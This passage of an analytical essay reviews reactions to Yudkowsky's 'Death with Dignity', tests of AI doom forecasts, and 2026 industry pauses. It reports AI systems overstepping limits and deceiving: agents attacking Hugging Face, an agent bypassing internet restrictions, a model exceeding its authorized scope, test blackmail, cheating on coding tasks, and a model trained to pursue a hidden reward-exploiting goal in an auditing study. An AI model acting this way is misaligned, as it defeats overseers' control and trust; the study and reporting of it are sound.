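Bensinger defended Yudkowsky's right to be publicly pessimistic. After a commenter mentioned the confusion and concern caused by Yudkowsky's statements, Bensinger said he suspected that people were holding pessimists to a higher standard than optimists. He argued that high and low values of P(doom) are both factual claims, so an ideal reasoner would examine them equally hard. He worried that special rules for alarming opinions would lead people to censor themselves. The commenter denied wanting a higher standard and wrote that people were confused because Yudkowsky had stated an extreme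 probability without explaining his reasons or how his view had changed.

Bensinger's rule is sensible, but it also applies to Yudkowsky. A claim that people have almost no chance of survival needs as much support as a claim that they are almost certain to survive, and the April post contained little support. Some of it was in the conversations MIRI had published over the winter, but these were very long, and Bensinger acknowledged that not everyone had time to read them. He preferred to publish too much and rely on summaries and discussion to clarify the material.

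One commenter had seen a private draft of the reasons, which Yudkowsky published two months after the April post as "AGI Ruin". They said the draft was worth several months of life, but called the April post a rant "so opaque and confusing" that it might do more harm than good. They still strongly upvoted the post, reasoning that it would deserve this even if it were only 5 percent as good as the draft.

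### "Tantamount to giving up"

The LessWrong user AI_WAIFU rejected the framing in a profane comment that drew wide support. AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, helping humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". Someone with that goal would not fight nearly as hard, which would probably lead to "ineffective doomerism" rather than dignity. AI_WAIFU proposed a volcano lair full of catgirls as a goal worth getting out of bed for.

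AI_WAIFU was especially annoyed to hear this from Yudkowsky, whose novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has a hero who refuses to accept death. One reader answered that Harry does not exist, so his attitude is irrelevant to what real people should do. Another replied that Yudkowsky had written Harry as an example of how a rational hero ought to behave, so readers could reasonably prefer the novel's advice to the post's.

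AI_WAIFU ended by resolving to think carefully, make a plan, play some stirring anime music and get to work. This was the kind of response Yudkowsky wanted, although AI_WAIFU was reacting against his advice. Bensinger wrote that he loved both the comment and the post. He thought AI_WAIFU was trying to keep people from losing motivation, while Yudkowsky was trying to keep them from losing touch with reality, and he advised people to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

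Some readers were too distressed to choose how they responded. One asked MIRI for guidance on mental health because the post had "literally brought me to tears". This reader guessed that the idea of doom badly hurt 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers, but admitted knowing little about their state of mind. Another reader said that people can face reality without making themselves miserable. Someone replied that this was impossible after "the anime protagonist just told everyone that there's no hope", and said they planned to go drinking.

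One commenter hoped to be among the people who can "go out swinging" if the situation ever felt hopeless. The user lc replied that, in lc's experience, most people can't. If lc was right, AI_WAIFU's defiance is a poor guide to how the typical reader responded.

Another reader felt like "going crazy" at how many upvotes the post got when it seemed unlikely to make anyone happier or more productive, and asked people to explain their votes. Bensinger liked the push toward candor and thought Yudkowsky's warnings against comforting lies and assumptions would help a minority of people in the field, though not a tiny one. One reader put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wanted people to share their beliefs openly. Another just wanted to give Yudkowsky a hug. A more worrying answer came from a reader who trusted MIRI's reasoning so much that they adopted Yudkowsky and MIRI's view of the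 most likely outcome as their own. Upvotes from such readers show confidence in Yudkowsky, but they are not independent evidence that he was right.

Researchers had a more practical complaint. Yudkowsky seemed to think that almost every approach to alignment would fail, including those of people MIRI had inspired. One commenter asked whether these researchers were supposed to give up, work for MIRI, or do something else, and wrote that the lack of an answer had left some of them feeling "hung out to dry". Bensinger replied by quoting the September 2021 chat, in which Yudkowsky had said he didn't know how he would direct other researchers. Bensinger's own suggestions included helping people in machine learning think more clearly about the danger and recruiting physicists, who might bring new ideas. He also encouraged people to try to solve alignment themselves, even if they expected to fail.

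These were sensible suggestions, but they appeared in a comment that many readers of the post never reached. Bensinger admitted that MIRI was "overdue" for a statement of its strategy and hoped to publish one soon. MIRI published its strategy update in January 2024, 21 months later. Yudkowsky could not honestly have given researchers a promising plan if he had none, but MIRI could have told them sooner what it still considered worth doing.

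### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, proposed a different name for the same strategy. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but said they should not think of this as dying with dignity.

His alternative came from the card game Magic: The Gathering, by way of a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. An "out" is an event that would let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card. For a player who is far behind, limiting the damage usually just means losing more slowly. A good player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come, even if it probably won't.

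Ladish thought the name mattered because people can't easily set aside what a phrase normally means. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He pictured such a patient as peaceful and resigned, and a player looking for outs (remaining ways to win) as careful and engaged. Yudkowsky had defined dignity as improving humanity's odds and flatly denied that he meant giving up, but the word "dying" still suggested resignation to Ladish. Ladish also objected to Yudkowsky's advice not to focus one's emotions on survival. Thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning, and he saw no contradiction between hope and long odds.

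Playing to an out risks wishful thinking. Yudkowsky had warned people against staking everything on one clever scheme, and a player who waits for one card seems to do that. Ladish admitted the risk, but answered that people have to find a real out before they can play to it, so someone without one should spend the time looking rather than settle for the nearest thing to a plan. He also thought that survival would probably require several unlikely things to go right. A person can reasonably work on one of them without believing that the others will happen.

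Suppose survival requires three independent successes, each with a 10 percent chance, for a 0.1 percent chance overall. Someone who raises one of these chances to 20 percent doubles the chance of survival to 0.2 percent. A person can do this worthwhile work while being completely realistic about the total. Someone who assumes the other two will succeed will think the same work has raised the chance of survival from 10 to 20 percent, and may take risks that make sense only at those odds. Ladish's answer therefore works for people who keep all three chances in mind.

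In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader stressed that Magic players know which cards are in their decks, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Suppose people know of one way to survive, with a 1 percent chance, and the ways they haven't thought of add another 4 percent. A desperate plan that doubles the known chance but halves the others would cut the total chance of survival from 5 to 4 percent, yet it would look like an improvement from 1 to 2 percent because people would count only the way they know.

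A second commenter thought that when the outs are this uncertain, people should just make generally good moves. The commenter added that if the advice comes down to learning more about the situation, people should drop the card-game language. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone else would find one.

Another reader doubted that the idea would work for a large group, because a hundred people each playing to their own outs without shared leadership might do many unrelated things and get in one another's way. The reader also disliked "die with dignity" as a slogan and suspected that people liked Ladish's mainly because it was less depressing.

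Commenters also worried about violence, since doing great damage is much easier than solving alignment, and a slogan could persuade even a few people that they had to try something extreme. Ladish thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans usually carry them out badly, and cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. That example is only partly reassuring, because the attack still killed people.

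Yudkowsky's wording had not prevented such thinking, either. In the comments on his post, one reader asked about strategies that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight". Their ideas included putting an electrode in one researcher's pleasure center, letting another researcher control it, and giving both of them methamphetamine and LSD. Another commenter could imagine a third world war helping if the two sides destroyed each other's chip factories. Others objected that such plans would do terrible things and almost certainly fail. Although Yudkowsky's post had made the same argument at length, these readers had absorbed only its desperation.

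One of Ladish's readers defended the phrase "death with dignity" well. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can't choose between plans by asking which is most likely to succeed. They may still see that one is more dignified than another, and so choose the better plan. If people can detect differences in dignity that their estimates of survival miss, the phrase has a use that "play to your outs" lacks.

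Yudkowsky used it this way in early 2023, in a question session after he appeared on the podcast *Bankless*. According to the *Transcript*, when asked what OpenAI should do, he said he would rename the company "ClosedAI", end the publicity, make money quietly by selling to businesses, and try to build systems that were easier to align. He expected this to fail, but said OpenAI's staff "would have died with more dignity" than if they had pushed humanity off a cliff for the sake of their egos. The advice is quite specific, and anyone who thinks survival is possible could agree with most of it.

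Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that his own phrase was useful for people like him. He was not very confident that his phrase would be better for everyone.

### A true forecast can still be badly put

Readers argued about three things in Yudkowsky's post: whether his forecast was true, whether his framing helped people to work, and whether April Fools' Day was a good occasion for either. A reader could agree with him on one and disagree on another. The reader who put the chance of success at 30 percent rejected the forecast but still welcomed the post. Ladish objected to the framing even while accepting the forecast for the sake of argument.

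Nobody's mood is evidence about the forecast. A prediction can make people miserable and be true, or comfort them and be false. Yudkowsky made this point in the *Bankless* session when one of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, brought up people who dismissed him as the latest in a long line of doomsayers. He invited listeners to suppose that they knew nothing about AI or nuclear weapons except that somebody had said each would destroy the world, and that nuclear weapons had not. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict from a short record, estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n cases as

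(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After one failed prediction of catastrophe, the rule gives a one-third chance of catastrophe from AI. Yudkowsky noted that people could add many more failed predictions, including a neighbor's claim that the sky was falling. After eight, the rule gives 10 percent. But people could reach this figure without learning anything about AI, and he argued that they would have to study how AI works to do better. He is right that psychoanalyzing a pessimist is no substitute for examining his reasons, and neither is trusting Yudkowsky because he sounded sincere.

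People disagreed about the framing's psychological effect. Yudkowsky meant the phrase to keep people working, but for AI_WAIFU and Ladish it did the opposite. Neither had asked him to hide his estimate or to lie, so Vaniver's argument against lying, though correct, does not address their objection. Yudkowsky could have published the same forecast and advice under another name. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, expecting the result to be just as accurate and have a better effect.

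A better name would have helped only people who were upset by the name. The reader who went drinking had reacted to hearing that there was no hope. Another LessWrong reader, replying to advice about living in the present, envied a wife who apparently had no idea that anyone held such beliefs. No change of wording could have spared these readers unless it hid the forecast from them.

The harm done by the discouragement also depends on whether the forecast was right. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him, the day before he wrote, that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt the researcher's motivation. Ladish took this as proof that the problem was real, but did not know how large it was. The world lost little if that researcher's work had no chance of helping, as Yudkowsky believed of nearly all alignment research, but it lost something valuable if Christiano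 was right that such work could help a great deal. In that case, Yudkowsky's honesty did harm that he would not have recognized, because he believed the work was very unlikely to help.

The disagreement came up again when MIRI put policy ahead of research in 2024. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". MIRI's leaders had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so some of them might have thought that dissuading people from it would help them spend their careers better.

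The April Fools' format is much harder to defend than the forecast. Yudkowsky meant the date as a way out for people who might panic. He wrote that people moved by the usual reassurances would be "happier, more productive, and less disruptive" if they went on believing them. He had just spent several pages telling readers never to lie to keep people's spirits up. Letting readers mistake his real opinion for a joke is less serious than lying, but he did it partly to keep their spirits up.

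It also failed to protect the people who most needed it. Readers who knew Yudkowsky's work could see that he meant most of it, and some of them were badly shaken. Those who knew him less well had to guess, even though people who are supposed to act on a forecast need to know whether the forecaster believes it. One reader took so long to decide whether he had expressed his true thoughts that "candid" no longer seemed right without qualification.

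The confusion lasted into 2024, when a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed MIRI's newly published strategy as an improvement on the "deceptively dignified and misrepresentative resignation to death" of 2022. A few days later the commenter apologized for being nasty but left the remark up because more people had marked agreement with it than disagreement. The commenter concluded that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them.

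Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, found this puzzling, because in his experience people usually considered MIRI candid and honest, whether or not they agreed with it. He conceded that "Death with Dignity" had been "needlessly confusing", but said that this was "not the same thing as dishonest". He was right, since Yudkowsky had not tried to make anyone believe that humanity's prospects were worse than he thought. But by saying "needlessly", Bourgon implied that MIRI could have told people the same bad news without confusing them. The votes on one comment are poor evidence of how many people distrusted MIRI, since they came only from people who happened to read that far.

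MIRI later found a better way to be honest. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it had chosen its blunt tone deliberately and would accept losing some invitations in order to keep its reputation as "straight shooters". An organization with that policy would not publish its most important forecast on April Fools' Day, when readers expect hoaxes.

### Votes, surveys and headcounts

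LessWrong's members later judged the posts in their annual vote on the best posts of an earlier year, which is held after enough time has passed to see which ones lasted. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of the 5,330 posts published in 2022 reached the final vote. "AGI Ruin" came first, "Death with Dignity" second, Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" third, and Grace's case for slowing down AI fourth.

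The post ranked above more than 5,000 others, though one reader had been baffled to see it upvoted. Voters were rating importance, so someone whom the post had hurt could still call it extremely important. They could rate a post good, important or extremely important, worth one, four or nine points, or vote against it. The high rankings of Christiano's and Grace's posts suggest that voters rewarded different sides of the debate, including people who thought Yudkowsky was wrong about alignment or about what to do. The results also leave out anyone who had despaired and left LessWrong by then.

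Ordinary upvotes suggest a more divided reception. By April 2025, "Death with Dignity" had 354 points and 546 comments, while MIRI's "AGI Ruin" had 905 points and 701 comments. "Death with Dignity" thus had about half as many points per comment. This is consistent with people arguing about it more and liking it less, although its shorter, more emotional text may have been easier to comment on. One reader, later discussing a summary of the post, recalled that many in the community had thought it was bad and that some had considered it dangerous even to read.

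Readers' demand for help is a little more evidence. "A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom" appeared on 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post. It linked to Ladish's reply and received 247 points. A collection of mental health resources for people worried about alignment, published in May 2023, received 271, and another collection of approaches to confronting doom appeared as late as April 2025. Many LessWrong readers evidently wanted to know how to live with such a forecast. "Death with Dignity" probably influenced the first guide, given the timing and the link, but by May 2023 people had also seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, any of which could have frightened them.

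A survey of mental health among AI safety workers would face the same problem. If it found that a third of them were seriously anxious, the cause might be Yudkowsky's post, the danger itself, or the collapse of FTX, whose founder had paid for a good deal of AI safety work. Anxious people may also be more likely to enter the field. To measure the post's effect, researchers would need either answers the same people gave about how they felt shortly before and after it appeared, or a comparison of its readers with similar people who never saw it.

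The effect of the wording would be easier to isolate. A psychologist could give everyone the same bad odds on a difficult task, tell some of them to fail with dignity and others to play to their outs, and see who worked longer and who exaggerated their chances. This would test the point on which Ladish and Yudkowsky disagreed, but the results would apply less well to people who have to keep going for years on a problem that might kill them.

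Counts of people entering the field are an even weaker guide to what the posts did. If the roughly 300 full-time technical researchers of early 2023 later became 600, the total would be the same whether Yudkowsky had inspired 50 of the newcomers or driven away 50 other people. ChatGPT came out less than eight months after the April post and drew far more attention to AI, so it probably accounts for much more of any growth than the post does. Headcounts also leave out people like P., who try to help in their spare time, and don't show when researchers like the one Ladish spoke to stay in their jobs but care less about the work.

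The testimony from 2022 therefore remains the best direct evidence. It shows that the post moved a few people to act and hurt a few others. It doesn't show which group was larger, because people who comment tend to feel strongly, and those who were quietly discouraged had the least reason to comment.

Yudkowsky kept working. In the *Bankless* session, Adams quoted a line he attributed to an executive director at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight", and asked Yudkowsky whether that was really possible. Yudkowsky replied, "I mean, what else is there to do?" He said people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends, because there was nothing better to do. Adams said the original episode had left him "kind of shaken" and made him think a lot.

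A climate activist who replied to the tearful reader described a similar problem in the group Scientist Rebellion. It had members who went to jail on purpose and thought society might collapse within ten years. Some had become so depressed that they could no longer act, and the movement came to see this as one of the main threats to its work. It set up task forces and training, asked members which activities gave them energy and which drained it, and looked for work each could keep doing for at least another decade. The activist said this was helping and that optimism had turned out to be unnecessary. MIRI had given its readers the forecast and, in Yudkowsky's post, a way to think about it, but left most of this practical work to them.

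## Can the pessimism of the posts be tested?

Readers who wanted to test Yudkowsky's forecast had trouble finding anything to check. He expected many of the worst problems to appear only once an AI was able to kill everyone. Until then, an AI that will someday turn on people can look as polite and useful as one that never will. Critics concluded that no observation could count against his forecast, since good behavior would only mean that the dangerous AI had not arrived yet.

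### How much good behavior should count

Under Bayes' rule, how much an observation should change a belief depends on how likely the observation would be if the belief were true, compared with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose someone who is 95 percent sure that AI will kill everyone watches the newest systems for a year. If doom is coming, there is an 80 percent chance that they behave well that year, because they may be too weak to do much harm or clever enough to hide what they want. If doom is not coming, the chance is 95 percent. After a year of good behavior, the belief in doom should be

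(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.94

After the year, the belief is about one percentage point lower. The result depends mostly on the 80 percent, so the table shows what happens when that number changes and the other two stay the same. All these numbers are invented.

| Chance of a good year if doom is coming | Belief after a good year | Belief after a bad year | Good years needed to fall below 50% |
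|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% | No number is enough |
| 80% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 18 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.5% | 5 |

In the middle row, one good year is weak evidence, but 18 of them would reduce a near-certainty to a probability slightly below 50%, provided the years are independent. A million pleasant conversations with one chatbot are nowhere near a million independent observations, because a single hidden flaw or successful disguise would affect them all.

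The charge of unfalsifiability strictly applies only to the top row, where good behavior is equally likely whether or not doom is coming. A pessimist might end up there by arguing that a dangerous AI would always pretend to be safe. But if good behavior is equally likely either way, so is bad behavior, which means bad behavior is no evidence of doom. Someone who dismisses every reassuring result as a possible trick and counts every alarming one as confirmation is therefore making a mistake in arithmetic.

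People who agree about what happened can still disagree about which row they are in. In January 2026, David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, which reduced the odds to roughly a twelfth of their earlier level. Someone who started at 95 percent and thought the same evidence equally strong would have dropped to about 62 percent.

### The olympiad forecasts

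Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to make predictions that people would still be alive to check. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano reported that they had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk being clearly wrong. They had found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had named several things that seemed more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends and somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but couldn't find good terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world looked close. He also doubted that any single bet would decide much, since worldviews don't usually get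 "falsified so much as modestly undermined".

The economic question is still a test, though the result may come too late to be useful. If the world economy doubles in four years and people remain in charge of it, Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden end will look much less plausible.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for pre-university students. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. The AI had to exist before that olympiad and work under the contest's time limits. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

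Christiano also worked out how much the result should change an observer's trust in the two men. If an AI won gold, which Yudkowsky had thought twice as likely as Christiano had, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, and an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust him twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92 percent chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent. One commenter thought that a single question, to which neither man had given much time, should change an observer's trust by only about 5 percent. Christiano agreed that his own rule was unreasonable as advice.

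Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the company's system solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and the olympiad's president confirmed a score of 35 out of 42. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28, but experts had translated the problems for them and they had taken up to three days of computation. OpenAI also announced a score of 35 for its own model, whose answers three former medalists had graded.

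The bet also had a public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and a commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Christiano had been more confident about the hardest problem, though, and neither system solved it, so *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* called the outcome of the bet not very clear-cut. A former olympiad medalist had warned in 2022 that a program might win gold by solving the more routine problems while the hardest stayed far out of reach. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) went further, arguing that the gold medals showed little about progress because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than any problem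 an AI had solved.

Yudkowsky came closer than Christiano, but he too had thought gold improbable, or at least had not been willing to go above 16 percent. Other forecasts varied widely. In July 2021, one running median of public forecasts put an AI gold medal in 2043. But one commenter on Christiano's 2022 post gave a 30 percent chance by 2025, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would give a higher figure than Yudkowsky's.

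The result bears only indirectly on doom. Christiano had written in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in AI abilities, from 30 to 50 percent. If, to use invented figures, a hard takeoff carried a 60 percent risk of doom and a gradual one 10 percent, his overall estimate of doom would rise from 25 to 35 percent. This link is open to dispute, since someone who thinks both kinds of takeoff equally dangerous would learn nothing about doom from the contest.

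### GPT-4 and the literal-minded genie

Some claims in MIRI's older writings can be tested on newer AI systems. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the scene was "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

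GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people mean, even when they say it badly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leaders should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than they once did.

Barnett's argument was about a problem MIRI called value identification. Solving it takes something that can reliably tell people how good or bad an outcome is. A machine that understands values but lies about them or keeps quiet would not be enough. GPT-4 answers moral questions openly and about as sensibly as an ordinary person, so Barnett thought it was on the way to an adequate solution. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to *understand* human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 *cares* about them. Developers would still have to make a powerful AI act on the answers.

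According to Barnett, MIRI's leaders replied that they had always considered this last step the hard part. Soares had written that most of the problem was directing a powerful mind at any goal at all. Barnett responded by citing passages in which MIRI had treated both steps as hard. He also quoted a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Computers now understand English sentences very well, but nobody has used one to control Earth's destiny.

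Bensinger conceded part of this. He said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their models.

The size of the update should have depended on how much weight a pessimist had given the obstacle in question. Suppose a pessimist believes in two independent obstacles, each with a 90 percent chance of being fatal, so that humanity has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. If the first turns out not to be an obstacle, that chance rises to 10 percent. The pessimist still expects everyone to die, but by Yudkowsky's measure humanity has gained about 3.5 bits of dignity, which is more than Yudkowsky expected from most research projects. The gain is much smaller if the pessimist never gave the first obstacle much weight.

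There is a good argument for the smaller figure. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a rough description of human values may be fine for a chatbot but fail when a much more powerful system searches for the plans that score highest on it. If one plan in a million is disastrous but gets a top rating by mistake, a person who considers ten plans will probably never meet one, while an AI that considers ten million will find about ten on average and rank them among the best. More powerful systems may fail in this way, but GPT-4's good behavior can't show whether they will.

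Barnett thought the soundness of MIRI's current arguments mattered much more than whether its arguments ten years earlier had been mistaken. Still, one of MIRI's views met with contrary evidence, as Bensinger admitted, which makes it hard to argue that its views are completely untestable. A better criticism is that MIRI hardly changed its conclusion.

### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating people's jobs. In November 2025 he and his co-founders made the charge in full in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but most of it applies equally to "AGI Ruin". Barnett and his co-founders have an obvious interest in the answer, and they acknowledge in their first sentence that critics expect their work to destroy the world.

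They asked for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, and agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. A theory that predicts nothing until AI is superintelligent is, they wrote, "functionally unfalsifiable". They also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, and then explaining each surprise as something their theory had always allowed for.

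Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real motives because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many possible motives would lead her to do this, and she might be planning to poison everyone, but they think that is implausible without a specific reason to suspect her.

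This comparison leaves out the training. People trust the coworker because they know a lot about humans, and hardly any humans poison their colleagues. If a manager had fired one candidate after another until someone brought cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of kindness. Barnett and colleagues are right, though, that they still wouldn't be evidence of poison. Someone who distrusts a reassuring sign has reason to return to their earlier estimate of doom, which for most people was never 95 percent.

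The book's online appendix lists six kinds of real misconduct as evidence that AIs have alien drives. These include blackmail by one of Anthropic's models in a test, a chatbot that praised Hitler, and models that cheated at programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behavior is distinctly human. They have a point about the word "alien", since a machine trained on human writing could easily pick up human vices. But a superintelligence with ordinary human vices could still be dangerous.

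Two of their complaints also conflict. They wrote that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing so. If the theory does predict this, their observation counts against it, and the theory is falsifiable. If it predicts nothing about today's systems, their observation can't count against it. They could reply that the original theory failed and that Yudkowsky and Soares then retreated to an untestable one, but they would need an earlier text in which either man predicted that systems as weak as today's would plot murder. "AGI Ruin" mostly implies the opposite, because in point 14 an AI doesn't seriously consider killing its makers until it fully expects to win.

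Their case against a single critical try is easier to test. They deny that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs strong enough to destroy them. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. If AIs spend years at a similar level, able to resist control in some situations but not in others, people will have time to notice problems and fix them. A commenter replied that getting better at aligning weak models does not remove the critical try, because people will eventually have to rely on a strong one. Both can be true, because people could get years of practice with weaker AIs and still face something new when they first rely on a strong one.

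### Why wait for the evidence?

Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for proof. In point 37 of "AGI Ruin", he described a bright young scientist who takes on a problem that turns out to be very hard. The scientist ignores warnings from the field's cynical veterans, fails badly, and becomes the next cynical veteran. This is a tolerable way for a science to learn, but if the first big failure in AI kills everyone, the field will never have any veterans. Yudkowsky therefore told readers to "do the Bayesian thing" and adopt the veteran's view now, since they could predict that they would hold it later.

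The principle is sound. In the middle row of the table, the belief has an 81 percent chance of falling to 94.1 percent and a 19 percent chance of rising to 98.7 percent, and the weighted average of these is the 95 percent it started from. Anyone who expects to become more pessimistic *on average* should already be more pessimistic.

Point 37 is a reason to be more pessimistic, though, without showing how much more. Veterans of rocketry learned that rockets blow up more often than beginners think, not that nobody would ever reach orbit. A reader who has already allowed for unpleasant surprises should not allow for them again, and Yudkowsky gave no reason why a proper allowance would leave the chance of survival at about 0 percent.

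He had a stronger case in point 43, where he complained about people who respond to a warning of lethal danger by saying they will have to wait for experimental evidence. If the decisive experiment might kill everyone, waiting for its result has consequences of its own. That is a good reason to take precautions, but the danger remains untested.

Others argued that optimists face the same test. One LessWrong commenter imagined a dog in a burning room. The people who expect the dog to die have predicted events better than those who thought the fire would go out. But neither they nor the people who expect the fire to grow hotter and somehow spare the dog have made predictions that distinguish the two views. The commenter concluded that if two theories predict the same things, neither side can dismiss the other's theory as untestable.

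Another commenter disagreed, using the color of the sky as an example. Under one theory the sky is green, under a second it is not green, and under a third it could be either. Looking up can refute the first or the second but never the third, which makes the third worse, in an ordinary sense, than both others. Before the Mechanize essay, Barnett made a similar point when he complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before doom.

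The first commenter is right on the narrow question of what good behavior shows. In the top row of the table, people who start at 95 percent and people who start at 5 percent both stay where they were. An optimist who agrees that dangerous AIs would behave well for now therefore can't count each peaceful year as evidence for optimism. Optimists also have an unfair advantage when they cite the historical record, because anyone who checks it will find that AI has not yet killed everyone, whether the world is safe or will end the next day.

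The remaining disagreement comes from different starting points. Barnett put the risk of doom this century below 20 percent, and he believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent without a global pause. Another reader of the Mechanize essay, who was optimistic about alignment, agreed that arguments for doom were unfalsifiable but added that this did not make them wrong. This reader thought much of a person's estimate depends on their prior beliefs and on how far they trust theory without experiments.

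Some claims in the 2022 posts are about the years before any catastrophe. Events since 2022 can count for or against these claims, even if they can't settle the forecast of catastrophe.

### Will managers stop when warned?

The April post includes a short scene set in an AI company. Somebody using Olah's methods reports that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows. They decide not to shut the project down because the warning is uncertain, competitors are close behind, and nothing can be done anyway if the prophets of doom are right. The project continues, and the signal soon disappears.

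In the summer of 2026, managers did stop some work for a while. In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

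On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests" that the company also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

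These decisions count against the claim that managers will ignore a warning. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample, because the warning came from the company's own tests and the company gave up a product in response. The other decisions are weaker evidence, because an attack on another company is hardly a highly speculative warning. Managers who respond to an attack might still ignore a strange pattern in a network's numbers. None of these companies has given up building more powerful AI, either. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the previous model in the series, within a week of restarting its largest training run.

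Yudkowsky also predicted that if careful companies held back, others would go on, and the evidence so far supports him. Two days after OpenAI's September incident, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, "Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5"). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, though it restricted access at first. Yudkowsky seems to have been less right about Facebook, now Meta, which he liked to cast as the villain. Meta held back a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026), but Mark Zuckerberg also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

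### Can people find out what an AI wants?

Yudkowsky expected research on the insides of neural networks to produce, at best, a vague warning. He also thought a company that knew its AI was planning to kill people would be no closer to building one that wasn't.

Anthropic tested the first claim by hiding a goal in a model and asking people to find it, an exercise Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks of the automated raters that score such models. For example, the raters supposedly scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model would add it where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its internals and training data identified the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could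 only talk to the model, did not.

This is better than a vague warning. But the researchers had planted the goal themselves, it was a fairly silly one, and the model was not capable enough to resist the investigation. The teams could also search the training data, which contained traces of the goal, so their success was not due entirely to methods for reading networks.

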